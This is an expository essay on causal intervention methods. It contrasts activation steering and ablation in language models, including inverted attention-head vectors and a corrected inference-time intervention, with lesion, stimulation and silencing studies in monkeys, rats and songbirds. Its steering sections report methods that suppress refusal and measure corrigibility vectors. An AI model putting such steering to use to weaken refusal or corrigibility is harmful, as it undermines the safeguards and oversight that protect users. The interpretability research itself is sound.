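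| Model and concept | AUC | Effect size | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, wealth-seeking | 0.97 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Ministral 8B, corrigibility | 0.97 | 0.77 | −0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, corrigibility | 0.95 | 0.23 | −0.99 |

These examples were selected, so they don't show how common inversion is. In a full sweep of Gemma, 529 heads detected a concept well, of which 42 had strongly inverted vectors and 52 had strong ordinary ones. Strong here means an effect size of at least 0.3 and a rank correlation of at least 0.8, in either direction. Of 91 whole-layer vectors, none was strongly inverted and 9 were strong and ordinary. A layer's output sums the contributions of many heads, so the heads that oppose a concept are probably outweighed there.

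The difference between two averages, v = m₊ − m₋, can detect a concept and still suppress it when added. The average for texts that show the concept, m₊, is always further along v than m₋, because (m₊ − m₋)·v = |v|², which is positive. Adding a small amount αv changes the concept score by about α(g·v), where g is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The later layers determine g, and g·v can have either sign. For example, if v is (3, 1) and g is (−1, 1), then |v|² is 10 and g·v is −2, so adding a small amount of v lowers the score.

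For the same reason, good detection doesn't guarantee strong control. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of public figures. The separation between positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated with how well steering worked (r = −0.045).

An inverted vector suggests that the head suppresses the concept whenever it is present, much as the copy-suppression head suppresses a favoured name, but the steering tests don't establish this for ordinary inputs. A strength of 1 adds the full average difference between the two sets of texts, and Torop and colleagues tried strengths of up to 200. Much of a response curve can therefore lie outside the natural range.

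### Finding and correcting the sign

Steering every head at every strength and scoring the generated text would take a lot of compute, so Torop and colleagues looked for a sign of inversion inside the model. They steered one head and measured how far the outputs of later heads moved along their own steering vectors for the same concept. They divided each later head's average movement by that head's usual spread across questions, then fitted a slope against the steering strength α. The steered head's spoof score is the average slope over all later heads that detect the concept.

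Spoof scores were mostly positive for ordinary vectors and mostly negative for inverted ones. A positive score means that later heads moved as they do when the concept is present. The sign alone correctly classified 82 percent of 90 vectors, half of which were inverted. Torop and colleagues measured the scores at the last token of the question, so the model's own answer could not have caused the difference. They treat the score as a diagnostic, not an explanation of why some heads are inverted.

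They used the spoof score to correct inference-time intervention, a method that steers the heads that best detect a concept, using the same sign for all of them. Their version reverses the sign for any head with a negative spoof score. It did better than the original in 27 of 30 experiments, with improvements of 0.9 to 138 percent. The experiments covered promoting and suppressing each concept in each model, and the three exceptions were all in Qwen.

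For refusal in Gemma, they also tried leaving the inverted heads unsteered. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 4 for refusal.

| Method | Promoting refusal | Suppressing refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Same sign for every head | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Inverted heads left unsteered | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| Inverted heads steered with the opposite sign | 3.18 | 2.15 |

Steering every head with the same sign did almost nothing, as one would expect if ordinary and inverted heads cancelled each other out. Part of the gap between the methods may come from the researchers choosing the number of heads and the strength separately for each. To promote refusal, they used 128 heads with the corrected method and 16 with the original. But when they compared the two methods at equal numbers of heads across all models and concepts, the corrected one still did better in 147 of 180 comparisons.

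### The size and direction of a change

Researchers running a removal experiment can confuse a component that promotes a concept with one that detects the concept and feeds a mechanism that suppresses it. Suppose a component A outputs 3 whenever the concept is present. In one model the concept score is 20 + 2A, and in another it is 20 − 2A.

| Value of A | −3 | 0 (removed) | 3 (unchanged) | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
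| Score if A promotes the concept | 14 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
| Score if A feeds a suppressor | 26 | 20 | 14 | 8 |

Removing A changes the score by 6 in both models, so a researcher who ranks components by the absolute or squared change would give A the same importance in each. Both measures discard the sign of the change. If the researcher reports the sign, removal alone is enough here to tell the promoter from the suppressor, because removing the promoter lowers the score and removing the suppressor raises it.

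Adding A at a range of negative and positive strengths shows whether it raises or lowers the score, even where removing it can't. Removal may change nothing because A is already near zero on the test prompts, or because a backup component compensates when A is missing. Larger shifts in A can outweigh that compensation. Neither experiment shows what A detects, so to call it a detector, the researcher also needs to measure how its unaltered output differs between texts with and without the concept.

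### Steering both ways when features are redundant

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against removal as a test of function. They studied sparse features in Gemma 3 4B that differ depending on whether the speaker is the default assistant, a character the model has been told to play, or a figure in a story. A sparse autoencoder often splits one concept across several features, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model also keeps the same information at several tokens, so if it is removed at one position, later layers can recover it from another. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers had linked to it.

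Steering adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies, so other components that carry the same information are less likely to mask its effect. Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted each feature's direction at twice the feature's peak activation and generated 72 texts per feature.

Subtracting features revealed effects that adding them did not. Adding any of 92 "narrative" features made the writing more vivid. Subtracting 11 of them made the writing plainer and also brought back the assistant's voice, either as commentary on the story or in the way a character spoke. Most of these 11 features were almost inactive in ordinary assistant conversations, so removing them there would have had little effect.

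The argument is a good reason not to conclude that a feature does nothing just because removing it has no effect. But if the model behaves the same without the feature because other features carry the same information, it doesn't depend on that feature alone. Removing all of these features together would test whether the model depends on the information. Steering tests whether the direction can produce the behaviour, and subtracting a large multiple of the direction can outweigh the other features.

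Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering takes the model outside its normal activations, and that they fixed the steering strength by convention to make the effects easy to judge. They therefore interpret only an effect's direction and consistency, not how it varies with strength. They also require the effect to appear both when the model always picks its most likely next token and when it samples at random.

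Consistency was a fairly easy test to pass. Of 150 random directions at similar strengths, 86 had effects that the judging model rated consistent enough to count. Most of these effects were hard to classify, and none brought out the assistant, so that specific effect is much better evidence than consistency alone.

### When adding and subtracting are not opposites

Adding and subtracting a concept vector can both fail to have the effects its construction suggests. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built vectors for mathematical concepts in two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each vector was the average activation on texts about one concept minus the average over all concepts.

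Gangloff then had the models write about a concept while adding or subtracting the vector of a broader concept that includes it, as rings include fields. Gangloff passed the finished text through the model again without steering and projected its average activation onto the broader concept's vector. The projection rose with addition and fell with subtraction only in a narrow range of strengths. In the larger model, this range was 0.15 to 0.55 times the typical length of an activation. In the smaller model, it began at 0.36 for addition and 0.24 for subtraction.

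Inside the window, the text changed modestly. In the smaller model, the broader concept's name normally appeared 0.51 times per 100 words. At a strength of 0.55, adding the vector raised the rate to 0.73 and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.33. A judging model detected the effect of subtracting the vector at one strength, but never the effect of adding it.

At strengths of 1.3 and above, subtracting the vector raised the readout by 28 to 209 standard deviations, while adding it changed the readout by between −12 and +3. The rise under subtraction reflected the breakdown of the text rather than a return of the concept, so it is not evidence that the vectors were inverted. At −1.3, the readouts of other concepts rose too, and the steered concept's increase ranked only 62nd to 68th among 136. The text had also become incoherent, with repeated connecting words under addition and stray punctuation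 under subtraction.

A simpler explanation for the weak effect inside the window is that the concept vector barely overlaps with the writing vector, the direction that most raises the score of the concept's name. In Gangloff's estimates, the two were almost at right angles for most mathematical concepts, with a typical cosine of 0.01 to 0.02. Adding the concept vector therefore moves the activations along the writing vector by only 1 to 2% of the strength used, so it would need 50 to 100 times the strength to promote the name as much as adding the writing vector itself. For emotions, whose concept vectors steer text more easily, the average cosine was 0.06 to 0.09.

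In one variation, setting the coordinate along a concept vector to zero suppressed the concept more cleanly than subtracting the vector did, and lowered the readout by 0.58 standard deviations. Holding the coordinate at up to 1.5 times its natural level did not amplify the concept.

### A layer whose effect changes sign

Even a small intervention in a working model may not clearly count as strengthening or weakening a component. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B picks a number between 1 and 30. On one prompt the model chose 17, but it chose 15 when the value of a single neuron in layer 29 was raised from −9.86 to −8.04 just before the answer. This change increased the neuron's value but moved it closer to zero.

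This edit multiplied the odds of 17 against 23 by about 1.5, but it lowered the probability of 17 from 0.60 to 0.49 because 15 gained more. A researcher who measured only the gap between 17 and 23 would have concluded that the edit promoted 17.

Since 17 and 15 share their first digit, Huang and Liu could follow the edit's influence on the second digit. They partly undid this influence by replacing the outputs of attention heads in layer 33, and measured how far this moved the log-odds of 7 against 5 back towards 7. They then fixed the outputs of the MLPs in layers 34 and 35, separately and together, at their values without the replacement. The table shows the results on another prompt, where they replaced the outputs of all but one of the heads in layer 33.

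| Layer 35's MLP | Effect with layer 34's MLP free | Effect with layer 34's MLP held | Contribution of layer 34's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.0567 | 0.0460 | +0.0106 |
| Held | 0.0174 | 0.0292 | −0.0118 |

Layer 34's response strengthened the effect when layer 35's MLP could react to it, but the same response worked slightly against 7 when that MLP was fixed. The two contributions differ by 0.0225, which is the amount that depends on layer 35's MLP reacting to layer 34. Describing layer 34 as simply supporting or opposing 7 is therefore incomplete, even for one replacement on one prompt.

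These effects are tiny. A change of 0.01 in the log-odds alters the odds by about 1 percent, and the model kept answering 17 on this prompt. Huang and Liu also used saved activations to calculate the two results in which only one MLP was held fixed, without running the model again. The calculated values matched the measured ones to within about 0.00001, so rounding can't explain the change of sign. However, one prompt isn't enough to establish how often such reversals occur.

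### Reading a response curve

A response curve plots an output score against steering strength. Let y(s) be the change in the score at strength s. Measuring the same strength in both directions lets a researcher split the response into two parts:

- the part that reverses with the sign: [y(s) − y(−s)] ÷ 2
- the part that both signs share: [y(s) + y(−s)] ÷ 2

| Shape | y(−2) | y(2) | Reversing part | Shared part |
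|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Flat on the negative side | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Falling on both sides | −4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

A straight line suggests that the later layers respond in proportion to the change in the direction. The sign of its slope shows whether the direction promotes or suppresses the measured output. The slope holds only for the chosen prompts and output measure, and only when the same later components are free to respond.

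If the curve is flat on one side, later layers may not respond to values below a threshold, or other components may compensate in only one direction. The choice of output measure can also make one side look flat. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that a target concept's probability follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases. Suppose steering adds s to log-odds that start at −4. The probability is 0.018 without steering, 0.119 at s = 2 and 0.002 at s = −2. The curve looks almost flat on the negative side because the probability was already close to zero, even though the log-odds change by the same amount in both directions.

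A vector can also count as inverted if adding it suppresses the concept but subtracting it has no effect. For example, if the concept score is 0.5 at strengths of −2, −1 and 0, then 0.3 at 1 and 0.1 at 2, the effect size is 0.4 and the rank correlation is −0.89. The full curve is therefore more informative than these summary scores.

If a behaviour weakens both when a direction is added and when it is subtracted, this usually means that any large change damages the behaviour, although a component whose size matters more than its sign would produce the same result. Testing random directions at the same strengths helps to separate these explanations, because if the damage is general, random directions should cause it too. Bas and Novak found that trait expression typically rose at low positive strengths and then fell, while the text's coherence fell throughout. They didn't test negative strengths,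 so their curves can't show whether subtraction would suppress the traits.

Small improvements also need to be checked by reversing the vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that some weak steering vectors raised Gemma 2 2B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Reversing them removed the gains or turned them into losses. If any slight disturbance helped, the reversed vectors should have raised the score too.

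If the effect varies smoothly with strength, halving a small strength roughly halves the part of the effect that reverses when the strength changes sign, but reduces the part that stays the same to about a quarter. Testing several small strengths on both sides of zero is therefore the best way to find a direction's sign before general damage obscures it, provided the effects are large enough to measure.

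## Lesions, stimulation and brief silencing in the monkey's motion area

Researchers can steer a language model in both directions because its activations can go below zero. Neurons signal mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes, and their firing rates can't go below zero. A neuroscientist can therefore silence a neuron or make it fire more, but can't make its activity negative. The closest equivalent to inverting a group of neurons is exciting another group that favours the opposite answer, if one exists. The middle temporal area (MT), part of the monkey's visual cortex, has such opposing groups, and researchers have tested the effects of lesions, electrical stimulation and brief silencing there using much the same task.

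### Judging which way the dots move

More than 90 percent of MT neurons fire more for some directions of motion than for others. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes their arrangement in columns. Neurons in one column share a preferred direction, which changes gradually from column to column. Each neuron responds only to motion in one part of the visual field.

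In the task, a monkey looks at a central point while a patch of flickering dots appears to one side. Some of the dots move together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest appear at random. The percentage that move together is called the coherence. The monkey then reports the direction by looking at one of two targets, and gets a drink if it is right.

Experimenters plot the share of choices in one direction against coherence, which gives an S-shaped curve. A shallower curve means the monkey has become less sensitive to motion, and a sideways shift means it has become biased. The size of the shift is the amount of real motion that would have had the same effect.

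### Recovery after a lesion

Newsome and colleagues injected a toxin that kills neurons into MT on one side of the brain, destroying 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex. The next day, the monkey needed 3 to 8 times as much coherence to reach 82 percent correct in the half of its visual field opposite the lesion. It performed normally in the other half, so the lesion had not simply made it tired or inattentive. It could judge the orientation of faint, stationary stripes in the affected half as well as before. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

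After a small lesion in MT, one monkey recovered completely within a week with daily practice. In another monkey, the researchers destroyed all of MT on one side, and its performance improved after the first week but never fully recovered. Surviving parts of MT may have helped after the small lesion, but recovery after the complete one must have involved other pathways. An experimenter who first tested the monkey with the small lesion a week later would have found no deficit and might have concluded that the tissue had no role in the task.

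The lesion also does not establish what MT contributes. Newsome and colleagues point out that MT might only supply a steady background drive to another area that computes the direction of motion. Zeroing a component in a language model has the same problem, because it removes the component's constant output along with the part that varies.

They therefore tested whether MT neurons carry enough information for the task. They recorded from 60 neurons and compared each with an imaginary "antineuron", identical except that it preferred the opposite direction. For 76 percent of the neurons, an observer who always chose the preferred direction of whichever of the two fired more would have had a threshold within a factor of two of the monkey's. The information is available in MT, but recordings can't show that the monkey uses it.

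### Stimulating a cluster

To test this, Newsome and colleagues passed a weak current through an electrode in MT while the dots were visible. They chose sites where the preferred direction stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres, and used a current that directly excites neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip. They stimulated on half of the trials, chosen at random so the monkey could not anticipate it.

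Stimulation significantly changed the choices at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 the monkey chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. The shift was equivalent to adding 7.7 percentage points of coherence at one site and 20.1 at another. In one case, stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart biased the choices in opposite directions. The effect shrank greatly or disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons respond to.

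Choices shifted toward the preferred direction at nearly every effective site, whereas a general disruption would have made them less accurate without favouring that direction. The result rules out the idea that MT supplies only a background drive. It doesn't show that any one cluster is necessary, and about half the sites had no detectable effect.

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer as soon as they were ready, to study how the rest of the brain uses these signals. At the 15 of 20 sites where stimulation affected choices, stimulation sped up choices in the preferred direction by 39 milliseconds in one monkey and 37 in the other, and slowed choices in the opposite direction by 44 and 58 milliseconds.

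The slower choices of the opposite direction are the more informative result, because they suggest that spikes for one direction also count against the other. If stimulation had simply taken over the decision on some trials, the timing of the other trials should not have changed. If the brain had added up evidence for each direction separately and chosen whichever total reached a threshold first, the opposite choices should have become faster, because only the quickest could still win. Ditterich and colleagues conclude that the brain accumulates the difference in activity between the two groups of neurons until it reaches a threshold.

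### The brain's counterpart to inversion

An example with invented numbers shows what each intervention should do if the brain uses this difference. Ten clusters prefer rightward motion and ten prefer leftward motion. Each fires 20 spikes when there is no overall motion. Weak motion raises the clusters that prefer it to 22 spikes and lowers the others to 18. The difference is the right-preferring clusters' total minus the left-preferring clusters' total, and the monkey chooses right if it is positive. The bias is the average of the differences for weak rightward and weak leftward motion, and the signal is half the gap between them.

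| Intervention | Difference, rightward motion | Difference, leftward motion | Bias | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | −40 | 0 | 40 |
| Silence one right-preferring cluster | 18 | −58 | −20 | 38 |
| Hold one left-preferring cluster at 100 | −42 | −118 | −80 | 38 |
| Silence half of each group | 20 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Silence both groups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Silencing a right-preferring cluster and stimulating a left-preferring one both push the monkey's choice to the left. Both fix one cluster's output, so both remove the same small amount of information. But silencing pushes the choice less, because it can remove only the spikes a cluster was already firing, whereas stimulation can add many more.

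Silencing equal parts of both groups leaves the monkey unbiased but less sensitive. Silencing clusters in this area can therefore produce a bias or a loss of sensitivity, depending on how many are silenced and which direction they prefer.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, silenced a large part of MT with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing but spares nerve fibres passing through. They estimated that each injection silenced tissue within about 2.5 millimetres of the injection site, enough to include clusters of neurons with many different preferences. Over six sessions in two monkeys, sensitivity fell by 68.5 percent, with no systematic bias. Moving the motion to an unaffected part of the visual field restored performance.

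What counts as an opposite also depends on the task. *Linking neural population formatting to function* (2025) reports that stimulating MT can shift choices to a direction midway between the motion on the screen and the neurons' preference. When the monkey can report intermediate directions, exciting one group of neurons no longer simply reverses the effect of another. The comparison between two opposed groups may therefore reflect how the brain uses MT when there are only two answers, rather than a fixed property of MT.

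### Silencing a cluster with light

Fetsch, Odean and colleagues tested the second row of the table in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018). They used a virus to make MT neurons produce a protein that pumps chloride into the cell under red light, which suppresses firing. Dim light from a fibre affected neurons at most 300 to 500 micrometres away, and the researchers chose sites where these neurons shared a preferred direction. They turned the light on during a random half of the trials, over 23 sessions in two monkeys.

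Firing near the fibre fell by an average of 33 percent during the task, but the amount varied widely. On trials where it fell by more than about 45 percent, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction less often, a shift equivalent to 2.1 percentage points of coherence. On half of the trials, the monkeys could take a smaller, guaranteed reward instead of reporting a direction, which they did mostly when the motion was weak. The light shifted these choices by 2.9 points in the same direction. The monkeys' confidence therefore changed much as if the motion had changed.

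The bias is opposite to the one from stimulation and much smaller, both of which the difference model predicts. In the stimulation experiments, Ditterich and colleagues found average shifts of 13.7 and 27.7 points in their two monkeys. The sizes are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different monkeys and excited or suppressed different numbers of neurons.

The effect faded during a session. In the ten longest sessions, the shift was 3.5 points in the first 500 trials and a statistically insignificant 0.7 points afterwards. The light suppressed firing more in the later trials (40 percent against 28 percent), so the effect did not fade because the light had become less effective. The monkeys also had no obvious incentive to correct the bias, since they earned about 4 percent more reward on trials with the light, partly because it slightly increased their sensitivity.

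The effect also depended on how long the dots and the light stayed on. Within the first 500 trials, the shift was 4.7 points on short trials and 0.6 points on those longer than about 350 milliseconds. Simple accumulation doesn't predict this. If motion of coherence C adds kC to the difference each second, and the light subtracts s, the total after T seconds is

(kC − s) × T

This is zero when C = s/k for any T, so the shift should be the same for short and long trials. The light also suppressed early activity equally in both, and the monkey couldn't know in advance how long a trial would last.

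Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later areas detect that the suppressed activity is abnormal and begin to rely on other sources, at first a few hundred milliseconds into each trial and eventually from the start. When they reanalysed earlier data from one of the monkeys, the bias from electrical stimulation didn't fade, although an earlier study had found that it could. The brain may therefore compensate more easily for missing activity than for added activity, but the two experiments also differed in method.

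The evidence for fading is weaker than the averages suggest. Most individual sessions showed no reliable effect of the light, and the researchers first noticed the decline while collecting the data. The difference between short and long trials was only marginally significant for choices, though clearer for confidence. Still, someone who averaged over whole sessions could easily have concluded that the suppressed neurons had no role.

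### An area that tracks the decision

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is involved in directing attention and eye movements. During the dots task, an LIP neuron's firing gradually rises before the monkey looks at the target in the part of space the neuron responds to, and falls before it looks at the other target. Stronger motion makes the change faster, as if the neuron were adding up evidence.

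Katz and colleagues compared how well MT and LIP neurons predicted a monkey's choices when the motion was identical. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70. The researchers then silenced LIP where they had found these neurons, with one of the two targets in the affected part of space.

Over 21 sessions in the same two monkeys, sensitivity fell by 3.7 percent and the curve barely shifted, and neither change was statistically significant. The area whose activity best predicted the decision therefore seemed to matter far less than MT. The drug did affect another task, in which the monkeys could freely choose either of two remembered targets. They chose the one on the affected side 8.9 percent less often, and their eye movements to that side became less accurate.

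Katz and colleagues looked for signs that other areas were compensating. Performance showed no systematic trend within or across sessions. In 13 sessions they also tested the monkeys during the infusion, and again found no systematic change. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the affected side, so LIP in the other hemisphere would be less able to help. The difference model predicts a loss of sensitivity in this case, because the drug should affect the neurons for both answers, but performance didn't clearly change.

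They concluded that LIP activity may reflect a decision computed elsewhere. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, give evidence that MT carries signals of this kind. They recorded slow voltage fluctuations, which partly reflect the input an area receives, before and after stopping the neurons from firing with muscimol. In one frequency band, the fluctuations weakly predicted choices before the drug (0.509) but not after it (0.499). In a lower band, they predicted choices equally well before and after (0.517 and 0.518).

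The signal in the lower band can't depend on local firing, so at least some decision-related activity comes from other areas. An area can therefore carry a signal about a decision even when it can't be influencing that decision. MT may still use the input from other areas when its neurons can fire.

### A deficit in the first hundred trials

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) mapped the relevant LIP neurons in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys and tried to silence most of them. They used muscimol in three monkeys. In the fourth, they gave the neurons an artificial receptor that suppresses firing in response to a drug. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

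In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In the sessions where this bias was significant at the start, the monkeys were right on about 60 percent of trials when the correct target was on the affected side and 80 to 100 percent when it was on the other side. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500. It also weakened from session to session in the three monkeys that received muscimol.

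Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout. At the end of the sessions, two of the monkeys still preferred a treat on the unaffected side, so the drug was still affecting their behaviour. The monkeys seem to have compensated only on the practised task.

Choosing sessions because they began with a strong bias can exaggerate the later decline, since some of the initial bias will be due to chance. But chance alone would make the bias drop as soon as the selected trials ended, not fade over hundreds of trials, and it can't explain the decline across sessions.

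### Two readings of the LIP experiments

Jeurissen and colleagues argue that LIP normally contributes to these decisions and that other neurons can take over. They estimate that they silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues did. With more of LIP still working, compensation in the earlier study could have been too fast to detect. They also suggest that the moving patterns in that study were so easy to see that the monkeys may not have needed to add up evidence over time. This explanation is less convincing, because silencing MT reduced the influence of the motion roughly evenly over the whole trial, which suggests that the monkeys used the motion throughout. Katz and colleagues also found no deficit from silencing LIP in two sessions with ordinary moving dots.

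On the other reading, the bias comes from LIP's role in choosing where to look. Silencing LIP makes monkeys avoid one side even when there is no evidence to weigh, so a bias in the dots task needn't mean that LIP adds up evidence. Effects on sensitivity would show this more directly, but they varied between monkeys. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the LIP in the other hemisphere represents evidence for both answers, so silencing one side should mainly produce a bias. This is a reasonable defence, but it means their experiment can't easily distinguish a loss of evidence from a preference for one side. The test with both targets on the affected side could help to distinguish them. Its negative result favours Katz and colleagues' view, although it comes from six sessions in which a smaller area was silenced.

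The two sets of results are compatible if the question is only whether monkeys need LIP. Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys made more errors without it at first, then learned to compensate. Earlier, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated LIP neurons, which slightly increased the number of choices towards the part of space those neurons represent. Stimulation also made those choices faster and the opposite ones slower, as in MT. If adding a signal in LIP affects choices but monkeys can learn to manage without LIP, the results fit an OR gate, where another route can produce the same result. Katz and colleagues object that stimulation also activates connected areas, so the effect may not come from LIP itself.

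Later work suggests that the answer depends on what the silenced neurons have to do. Katz and colleagues had placed a target in the affected part of space, and noted that placing the moving pattern there instead might reveal more. Researchers at the University of Chicago have since found that silencing LIP impaired monkeys' judgements of visual patterns, and that these judgements recovered as the drug wore off. Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* reports that the researchers see this as evidence that LIP helps evaluate what the animal sees, whereas the 2016 study tested only the planning of eye movements.

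Training may matter too. *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history* (2023) compares LIP activity in monkeys that perform the same tasks after different training, and reports that the way LIP encodes decisions reflects that training. If training changes how LIP represents a decision, it may also change how much the decision depends on LIP, so a result from two or four monkeys may not apply to others.

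*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports an experiment that silenced part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements. LIP activity then built up for longer and reached 26.4 spikes a second before the decision ended, instead of 20.6. This suggests that the threshold for ending a decision lies downstream of LIP. The rise would be expected if the colliculus acts on LIP's signal, but LIP activity could also have risen further simply because the decision took longer.

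In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026), monkeys reported first that they had decided, and only later what they had decided. Among 3,566 LIP neurons, largely separate groups carried information about the choice and about its timing, and activity related to the choice increasingly predicted later activity related to its timing. The researchers recorded these neurons without interfering with them, so the study can't show that either group is necessary.

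It does suggest that the silencing experiments could have missed a change in how long the monkey needed to reach a decision. In both Katz and colleagues' task and the dots task that Jeurissen and colleagues used, the experimenters set how long the monkey watched the motion. A better test would silence LIP in both hemispheres, let the monkey answer when ready, and analyse the first hundred trials separately.

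## When silencing a brain area disrupts a task the area does not perform

When monkeys learn to perform a task without LIP, other neurons may have taken over its function. But a deficit can also appear and then fade when the silenced area never helped perform the task. Brain areas are so densely connected that suddenly silencing one can disturb others, and the area that does perform the task may work poorly until it adjusts to losing its usual input.

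Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) looked for this problem in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* by comparing sudden silencing with permanent lesions in rats and songbirds. They chose skills that an animal can't practise by accident, because practice after a lesion may let it relearn the ability. An animal uses basic vision and movement all day, but a rat can't practise pressing a lever without one, and a bird gets no practice when it isn't singing.

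### A skill that survives a lesion but not an injection

The rats had to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Each rat learned its own precise sequence of paw movements by trial and error. In an earlier study, researchers had destroyed the motor cortex, which helps control movement, in rats that already knew the task. Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015) shows two of these rats still making their own idiosyncratic movements on their first day of training after the lesion. The researchers first tested the rats in that study 5 to 10 days after the lesion.

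Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, the drug also used to silence MT and LIP, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side opposite the dominant paw. They estimated that the drug reached a much smaller volume than the lesions had destroyed. An hour and a half later, the rats often missed the right interval and their paw movements had lost their usual pattern. Each test lasted only ten minutes, so the rats had little time to compensate.

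One rat went through both procedures. Even the lowest dose of the drug disrupted its skill, but when the researchers later destroyed its motor cortex, they found no effect ten days afterwards. The rest of its nervous system could evidently produce the skill without motor cortex, though not within hours of losing it.

Exciting motor cortex similarly disrupted the skill. In five other rats, a flash of light at the first lever press made motor cortex neurons fire more. The same light caused no visible movement when the rats were resting. An abrupt increase or decrease in motor cortex activity was apparently enough to interfere with whatever was producing the movements.

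The birds were adult male zebra finches, which repeat one short song with little variation. An area called HVC is essential for the song and probably generates its timing. A smaller area, Nif, sends excitatory input to HVC. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds began singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before.

After muscimol silenced Nif in another five birds, they usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were variable and unstructured, like a young bird's first attempts. Adult birds make similar sounds after losing HVC itself. The drug probably hadn't leaked into HVC, because the same dose injected above Nif, closer to HVC, left the song intact.

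### Disturbance or relearning

Two explanations could account for why silencing did more harm than a lesion. Sudden silencing may exaggerate an area's role by disturbing other areas that depend on its input. Alternatively, a lesion may understate the role because the brain has relearned the task by another route before researchers test the animal. The evidence from lesioned rats and birds favours the first explanation, because the animals performed their old, individual patterns without the practice that relearning requires.

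Otchy and colleagues observed the disturbance directly by recording from HVC while they destroyed Nif on the same side with an electric current. They tried this in 11 birds and destroyed more than 80 percent of Nif in four. HVC's activity between songs fell sharply, then recovered over several hours. The birds started singing again after about an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and HVC's pattern of activity during singing was back to normal by the third.

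Across all 11 birds, HVC changed more when the current had destroyed more of Nif, so the loss of Nif, rather than the current itself, probably caused the change. These birds sang while they recovered, so this experiment alone can't rule out practice as the cause of their recovery. But HVC's pattern recovered mostly overnight, when they weren't singing, and the birds with lesions on both sides sang normally at the first opportunity.

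Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Suppose a neuron in the chain fires when its input reaches 10, and it gets 7 from the previous group and 5 from Nif, so it fires. Without Nif it gets only 7 and does not fire, and the song breaks off, even though Nif carried no information about which sound comes next. If the neuron's threshold then falls to 6, the chain works again.

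In the simulation, this kind of adjustment restored the song whether the neurons changed their thresholds or the strength of their inputs. The simulation also predicted that songs would slow down and stop early just after the lesion, and the birds' songs did both. The researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same recovery. They did not record downstream of motor cortex in the rats, so the explanation has direct support only in birds.

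Later work also suggests that Nif doesn't supply the song's pattern. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) describes an experiment that shone light on the endings of Nif's nerve fibres in HVC for 200 milliseconds during singing. The light altered HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds but did not measurably change the songs of four singing birds. HVC seems to tolerate a brief disturbance of this input much better than losing it completely.

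Zeroing a component in a language model resembles the injection more than the lesion. Self-repair may offset some of the loss, but the model's weights stay fixed, so it can't recalibrate as the brain did in the two days after the lesion. In the example, replacing Nif's signal with its mean, a constant 5, would keep the chain running.

### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues borrowed a distinction from genetics to describe these results. An area is permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the area's activity while it is happening but gets no essential information from it. It is instructive if it contributes information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. The same area can be permissive for one behaviour and instructive for another. For example, rats need motor cortex to learn the lever task, and Nif helps birds learn a song by imitation.

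Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) argue in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that an animal's recovery from losing an area does not show that the area was permissive, because other circuits may take over the work of an instructive area.

Electrical stimulation of either the frontal eye field, a part of the cortex, or the superior colliculus makes a monkey move its eyes. According to *Methods matter* (2018), permanently destroying one of these areas causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. The two areas therefore behave like the inputs to an OR gate, where either one is enough, so recovery after the first lesion is not evidence that the destroyed area only kept something else working.

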